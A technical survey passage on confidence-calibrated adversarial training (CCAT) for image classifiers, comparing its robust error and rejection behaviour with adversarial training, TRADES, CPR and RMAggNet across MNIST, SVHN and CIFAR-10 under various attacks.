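$E_{\text{clean}}$ counts the clean images that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. $E_{\text{adv}}$ counts the images it classifies correctly when clean but accepts and gets wrong after an attack. $A_{\text{clean}}$ counts all the clean images it accepts. $A_{\text{adv}}$ counts the images it labels correctly but rejects when clean, and then accepts with a wrong label after an attack.

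For example, suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly and accepts 971, 30 of which it mislabels. Under attack, it mislabels 300 images with enough confidence to pass the threshold, including 4 whose clean versions it rejected. The robust test error is (30 + 300)/(971 + 4), or about 34%. The classifier does not necessarily label the other 66% of attacked images correctly, because rejecting an attack also counts as a success.

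Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks, with repeated restarts, and kept the most confident wrong answer that any of them found for each image, so an image counts as an error if even one attack gets past the threshold. This is stricter than averaging the attacks or reporting only the best one. The attacks included versions of PGD aimed at CCAT's confidence scores and black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

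### Results on SVHN and CIFAR-10

Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT only on L-infinity attacks. On SVHN, they compared it with AT-50%, adversarial training in which half of each batch is clean. The table gives the robust test error with rejection, so lower is better:

| Attack | SVHN, AT-50% | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 68.4% |
| Larger L-infinity | 88.4% | 53.1% | 92.4% |
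| L2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 52.2% |

On SVHN, CCAT had fewer errors than adversarial training in every row, and its advantage was largest for L2 attacks. In the November version, CCAT also had a lower error rate under L1 attacks (20.8% versus 91.9%) and L0 attacks (2.7% versus 73.4%).

CCAT did better against L2 attacks, which it had never seen, than against the attacks used in its training, with error rates of 18.5% and 38.5% respectively. The sizes of the changes offer a partial explanation. In the November version, the L2 limit was 1, while changing all 3,072 values of an image by 0.03 gives an L2 length of about 1.66. The L2 attacker was therefore limited to a smaller change overall, but could concentrate it on a few pixels and change those by far more than 0.03. Adversarial training's error rate rose from 55.6% under the attacks it was trained on to 92.0% under the L2 attacks, so concentrated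 changes were a serious weakness for it.

Rejecting low-confidence predictions does little for an adversarially trained network if its confident predictions are often wrong. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) found this problem in a broad set of recent adversarial training methods. Better accuracy under attack did not reliably bring better uncertainty estimates, and several strong defenses became worse at ranking their predictions by reliability.

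CCAT did much worse on CIFAR-10. Under the attacks used in training, its error rate was 68.4%, compared with 43.5% for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes a network when its predictions for a clean image and an attacked version differ. The two networks had different architectures, so the training method may not account for the whole gap. In the November version, Stutz and colleagues used the same architecture for CCAT and ordinary adversarial training, and CCAT still had the higher error rate, at 67.9% compared with 62.3%.

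CCAT's protection also largely failed against larger L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10. Doubling epsilon to 0.06 in the November version raised its error rate to 91.5%, close to the 93.6% of adversarial training. The low confidence did not extend to these larger changes. A randomly chosen, correctly classified clean image received higher confidence than a randomly chosen successful adversarial example only 43% of the time. This is worse than chance, so a different threshold would not fix the problem. The hypothesis behind CCAT was therefore much better supported on house numbers than on photographs, at least for large L-infinity changes.

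On clean CIFAR-10 images, CCAT avoided most of the accuracy loss caused by adversarial training. Without rejection, its error rate was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for AT-50% and 8.3% for normal training (the last figure is from the November version). With rejection, its error rate fell to 6.7%, slightly below the 7.4% of a normally trained network that could also reject inputs. On SVHN, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy, as its error rate was 3.4%, compared with 3.6% for normal training.

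### Digits, noise and damaged images

On MNIST, the simplest dataset, adversarial training was better against the attacks used in training. Its error rate in the November version was 1.0%, while CCAT had 7.7% with the exponential formula for $\lambda$ and 21.9% with the power formula. When epsilon rose from 0.3 to 0.4, adversarial training failed on every image, and the two versions of CCAT failed on 40.0% and 29.0%. CCAT almost eliminated errors under L2 attacks, where adversarial training failed on 81.3% of images. But CCAT was less robust than adversarial training to L0 attacks, which were also unseen in training, with an error rate of 7.8% against 2.5%.

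Stutz and colleagues also started from random noise and altered it to make the networks as confident as possible, much as Hein and colleagues had done. Normally and adversarially trained networks accepted nearly all of these images, while CCAT rejected every one on all three datasets. These images are much easier to reject than attacked photographs because they look nothing like the training data.

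Images with ordinary damage, such as noise or altered contrast, are a more practical test. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of damage, the error rate among the images each network accepted was 8.5% for CCAT, 12.3% for normal training and 16.2% for adversarial training.

### How strong were the attacks?

Attacks on CCAT needed far more computation than attacks on adversarial training. The November version includes the following error rates on SVHN at an epsilon of 0.03, for the PGD attack that maximizes confidence in a wrong class:

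| Attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps from the original image | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| 200 steps from the original image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| 2,000 steps from the original image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 4,000 steps from the original image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 4,000 steps from a random point | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| All attacks, worst result for each image | 55.6% | 38.5% |

In the published version, PGD attacks needed 1,000 steps, and an evaluation with 200 would have made CCAT look almost invulnerable. The starting point mattered just as much. CCAT makes nearly uniform predictions over much of the allowed set, so a random starting point is probably one where the confidence hardly changes and the gradient gives little direction. PGD attacks therefore need to start from the original image.

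Even then, the best single attack in the published version produced an error rate of only 23.6% on SVHN, while all seven together produced 39.1%, because different attacks succeeded on different images. This gap was about 15 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for adversarial training in the November version.

Stutz and colleagues took the difficulty as a sign that confident adversarial examples are harder to find against CCAT. That may be a real advantage, since an attacker would have to try several methods and run them for a long time. But the gap could also mean that the attacks were too weak. The best attack missed many known adversarial examples, so all seven together may have missed others. The error rate of 39.1% is therefore a lower bound, and probably a looser one than the 56.0% for AT-50%. The starting point alone changed the result against CCAT from 23.3% to 5.2%, unlike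 in the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues.

Stutz and colleagues followed the recommendations in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses that includes a checklist of common mistakes. According to the guide, some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item. CCAT's 17-point lead over AT-50% against the SVHN attacks used in training is especially uncertain, because it is only slightly larger than the gap between the results for the best single attack and for all seven. The 70-point lead against L2 attacks leaves much more room for error.

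## Later tests of the defense and the cost of rejecting inputs

The attacks in the original evaluation of CCAT may have missed many adversarial examples. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues retrained CCAT with its original settings, attacked it differently and found many more confident errors. They also questioned whether rejecting an attacked image should carry no penalty, as in the original scoring.

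### A stronger attack

Chen and colleagues measured robustness with detection. An attacked image counts as a failure only if the classifier accepts it and gives it a wrong label. The clean image must also be accepted and labeled correctly, so the measure is

$$\Pr\big[f(x)=y \;\text{ and }\; f(x')\in\{y,\text{reject}\}\ \text{for every allowed } x'\big].$$

Robust test error (RErr) is a share of the inputs the classifier accepts, so a clean image it rejects mostly drops out of the calculation. Robustness with detection is a share of all test images, and rejecting a clean image counts as a failure. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the classifier accepts 941 clean images with the correct label, and the attack defeats 296 of them. Robustness with detection is then 64.5%, a failure rate of 35.5%, while RErr is about 34%. A larger difference is that on SVHN and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues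 let each classifier reject 5% of the clean images it labels correctly, instead of 1%, which makes an attack harder.

The original PGD attack on CCAT targets whichever wrong class has the highest probability at each step. Where the predictions are nearly uniform, that class may be ahead by only a tiny margin, and targeting it may not produce a confident error. Chen and colleagues ran a separate attack toward each of the nine wrong classes and kept the most confident error. They repeated this with three step sizes and several starting points. Each run took 200 steps, compared with 1,000 when they reran the original attack, but together the runs took more computation.

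The table shows robustness with detection, so higher is better. The last column shows results for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold, tested against the stronger attack combined with AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Largest change | CCAT, original attack | CCAT, stronger attack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (seen) | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| MNIST | 0.4 (unseen) | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
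| SVHN | 8/255 (seen) | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| SVHN | 16/255 (unseen) | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (seen) | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 (unseen) | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

CCAT's lead on SVHN disappeared. Adding AutoAttack lowered its score on the larger SVHN changes further, from 9.1% to 5.5%, so even the earlier, stronger attack had missed some errors. On MNIST, CCAT still resisted changes that completely defeated adversarial training. It also remained better on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it correctly labeled 93.2% of the clean images it accepted, compared with 90.6% for adversarial training, and it rejected fewer clean images.

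Every attack in these tests was an L-infinity attack, and the "unseen" ones differed only in allowing larger changes. Chen and colleagues did not retest CCAT's results against L2, L1 and L0 attacks, which included its largest leads on SVHN.

### Other attacks and a different confidence score

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, had already tested CCAT on CIFAR-10, including against L2 attacks. They set thresholds that reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs and measured accuracy on the rest. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had the same option to reject:

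| Attack | TRADES | CCAT | CCAT with rectified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.6% | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| L-infinity, 8/255, aimed at several wrong classes | 53.7% | 34.2% | 36.5% |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 37.6% | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| L2, 128/255 | 67.9% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

CCAT lost 17 points when attacks aimed at several wrong classes, while TRADES lost only 4. This agrees with a later finding by Chen and colleagues and suggests that attacks that do not try the classes separately are unusually likely to miss CCAT's weaknesses. CCAT had no advantage under L2 attacks here, though these changed the inputs only about half as much as the attacks in the original tests. These attacks also tried only to cause a wrong label, not a confident one, so the figures probably overstate CCAT's robustness.

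Pang and colleagues traced part of the problem to a mismatch between training and use. CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class during training, but the true class is unknown at test time, so the classifier rejects inputs based on the highest probability of any class. For a misclassified input, that probability belongs to a different class and may not be calibrated. The objection concerns imperfect training more than CCAT's target, because the target covers every class and a network that matched it exactly at the full epsilon would also have a low highest probability.

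The probability of the true class would be an excellent basis for rejection if it were available. When a classifier gives more than half of its probability to the class it predicts, the true class has more than half only if the prediction is right, because the probabilities add up to 1. For an adversarially trained network under PGD, Pang and colleagues measured 53.6% accuracy without rejection and 57.2% with rejection based on ordinary confidence. Rejection based on the probability of the true class would have raised accuracy to 88.8%.

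Their rectified confidence is an estimate of this missing number. A small additional network outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and is trained so that the factor times the ordinary confidence matches the probability of the true class. Rectified confidence improved CCAT in every row of the table, but by at most 3 points, far less than the actual probability of the true class would allow.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

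Florian Tramèr gave a general reason to expect such limits in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (2022). He considered a classifier that accepts an image, labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version changed by up to epsilon. If an attacker changes the image by at most epsilon/2, a defender can recover the correct label by searching everything within epsilon/2 of the attacked image for an input that the classifier accepts. The search must succeed because the original image is within that range. Any input it finds is at most epsilon from the original, so its label is correct.

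A classifier that detects attacks of size epsilon can therefore be turned into one that correctly classifies attacks of size epsilon/2 without rejecting any inputs. The two tasks are only "nearly" as hard as each other because the new classifier handles attacks half as large and relies on an exhaustive search that is far too slow to run. Detection could still be easier in practice, since the argument does not limit how much less computation detection might need.

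The reduction is a useful check on CCAT's scores. CCAT's 62.3% on SVHN at 16/255 would imply that a classifier with 62.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists. Chen and colleagues' best network without rejection, trained with TRADES, reached only 52.0%. The original SVHN score was therefore remarkable, and the stronger attack removed most of it. On MNIST, detecting attacks of size 0.4 on 75.5% of images implies only 75.5% robust accuracy at 0.2, and TRADES had already reached 89.3% at 0.3.

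### Rejecting images that the classifier gets right

Robustness with detection counts it as a success when a classifier rejects an image after an invisible change. Chen and colleagues found that CCAT can be made to reject 99.3% of MNIST test images with changes no larger than 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255. An attacker who cannot cause a wrong label can therefore still put the system out of service. Chen and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to set the speed.

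CCAT's training target invites this. With $\rho$ = 10 and a training epsilon of 0.3, a change of 0.02 gives

$$\lambda = \left(1-\frac{0.02}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.50,$$

so the target for the true class is about 0.50 + 0.50/10 = 0.55. Clean digits usually get confidence close to 1, and a threshold that rejects 1% of them can be well above 0.55. In the CCAT network that Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, trained on MNIST, it would be between 0.8 and 0.9. The target falls below such a threshold after a change of only one or two brightness levels.

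Chen and colleagues' measurements fit this arithmetic. They counted an image as a failure if an attack of up to 0.3 could produce an accepted wrong label, or if a much smaller change could cause a rejection. When they counted rejections only for changes of up to 0.003, 17.2% of images failed, compared with 16.8% when rejecting altered images never counted as a failure. When they counted rejections for changes of up to 0.015, 92.6% failed. These figures describe the worst change an attacker can find, so they don't mean that CCAT would reject most images with a little random noise.

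Fentham and colleagues measured how many of the rejected images CCAT could have labeled correctly. They made adversarial examples of size 0.05 on a separate MNIST network and gave them to CCAT. It labeled 91.2% of them correctly without a threshold but rejected them all with a threshold of just 0.3.

Their own method, RMAggNet, tries to correct mistakes before rejecting an input. For MNIST it uses 16 networks, each trained to detect whether a digit belongs to a particular group of about half the classes. Their outputs form a string of 16 bits, and each digit has its own codeword from a Reed-Muller code, a type of error-correcting code. Any two codewords differ in at least eight places, so the method can correct up to three wrong bits. If no codeword is within three bits of the string, it rejects the image.

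When PGD attacked each method directly, the results depended on the size of the change:

| Largest L-infinity change | Method | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | CCAT, threshold 0.3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.05 | RMAggNet, up to three corrections | 95.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.30 | CCAT, threshold 0.3 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | RMAggNet, up to three corrections | 2.1% | 9.0% | 88.9% |
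| 0.30 | RMAggNet, no corrections | 0.0% | 58.9% | 41.1% |

RMAggNet is far more useful than CCAT against small changes, while CCAT is far safer against large ones. CCAT also accepted no misclassified inputs under the L2 versions of PGD, again because it rejected everything. But its perfect record in these tests is weak evidence of safety, because Fentham and colleagues used standard attacks that are not designed to cause confident errors. Chen and colleagues used attacks designed to cause such errors and found that CCAT accepted some misclassified inputs on MNIST.

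Whether so much rejection is acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If a hospital's classifier rejects a scan, a radiologist can read it instead, and a few minutes of extra work is much better than a wrong diagnosis. CCAT's high rejection rate is reasonable there as long as attacks are rare. But an attacker who can alter thousands of scans could force radiologists to read them all, and the hospital would lose the benefit of the classifier.

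### Putting a price on rejection

Chen and colleagues proposed a rejection loss that falls as the change grows. One version is

$$\ell(r) = \left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t,$$

where $r$ is the size of the change and $t$ controls how fast the loss falls. With $t$ = 2, rejecting an unchanged image costs 1, the same as a wrong label. Rejecting an image changed by half of epsilon costs 0.25, and rejecting one changed by the full epsilon is free. The attacker picks whichever outcome costs the classifier more, an accepted error or a rejection, and the total robust loss is the average over all images.

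Their defense, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), rejects images that are close to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Suppose every clean image is correctly labeled and at least three quarters of epsilon from the boundary, and the classifier rejects anything within a quarter of epsilon of it. An image changed by less than half of epsilon stays outside the rejection zone and is still labeled correctly. A change of up to epsilon can push an image at most a quarter of epsilon past the boundary, so the classifier rejects every image it would otherwise mislabel.

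The decision boundaries of real networks are not known in advance, so CPR runs a small PGD attack on every input and rejects the input if the attack changes the prediction. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels. CPR works with any trained classifier, but the extra steps make each prediction much slower.

The table gives the total robust loss with $t$ = 2 under attacks of the size used in training, so lower is better:

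| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.945 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.097 | 0.542 | 0.507 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.133 | 0.454 | 0.443 |

CCAT's loss was close to the worst possible value of 1, much higher than even that of adversarial training with a simple threshold. This is partly because the measure penalizes rejecting attacked images, which is what CCAT is designed to do. But CPR also did better than CCAT when rejecting attacked images carried no penalty. On CIFAR-10, its robustness with detection was 56.7%, compared with 27.7% for CCAT. CCAT's best remaining result was against the larger changes on MNIST, where it scored 75.5% and CPR scored 90.4%.

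Chen and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defense, so CPR's scores should be read with some of the same caution as CCAT's original ones. CPR's internal attack has no simple gradient, so an outside attacker has to approximate the gradient, and a better approximation might find more errors. CPR correctly classified 89.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 images it accepted, compared with 93.2% for CCAT.

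### Recent work on rejection and unseen attacks

Rejection remains difficult for newer defenses. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* tested recent adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. To keep the risk of error at 5%, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of inputs. The paper's own method, evidential adversarial training, takes nearly the opposite approach to CCAT. It trains the network to keep both its prediction and its confidence stable under attack, so that it can accept an altered image and still label it correctly. Its accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the strongest earlier method tested, and its rejection was also more reliable. However, the evaluation relied on AutoAttack and PGD, and tests of CCAT have shown how much an attack aimed at confident errors can change the result.

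*Learning to Verify* (2026) argues against relying on a single confidence estimate, drawing on earlier work that combines several signals, such as a separate rejection output or agreement between models. CPR's consistency check is based on similar reasoning, since a confident prediction can still change after a tiny step.

Other researchers have tried to resist unseen attacks, as CCAT does, but without rejecting inputs. One method, purification, tries to remove the attacker's changes before an image reaches the classifier, so it still returns a usable label. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a purifier tuned on L-infinity attacks let a classifier label 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under unseen L1 attacks and 73.6% under unseen L2 attacks. The L2 limit was 1, as in the November version of the CCAT paper. CCAT's published error rate under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 52.2%, even though rejecting an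 attack counted as a success. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) found that purification generalizes better than adversarial training to attacks in other norms, but worse to different attacks within the same norm and size limit. A high score against one L2 attack may therefore not hold against another.

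*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) starts from an adversarially trained network and continues training it as new threat models appear, rather than trying to prepare for every attack in advance. This avoids CCAT's assumption that low confidence will carry over to unfamiliar changes to the input, but the defender has to know about a new kind of attack before training the network to resist it.
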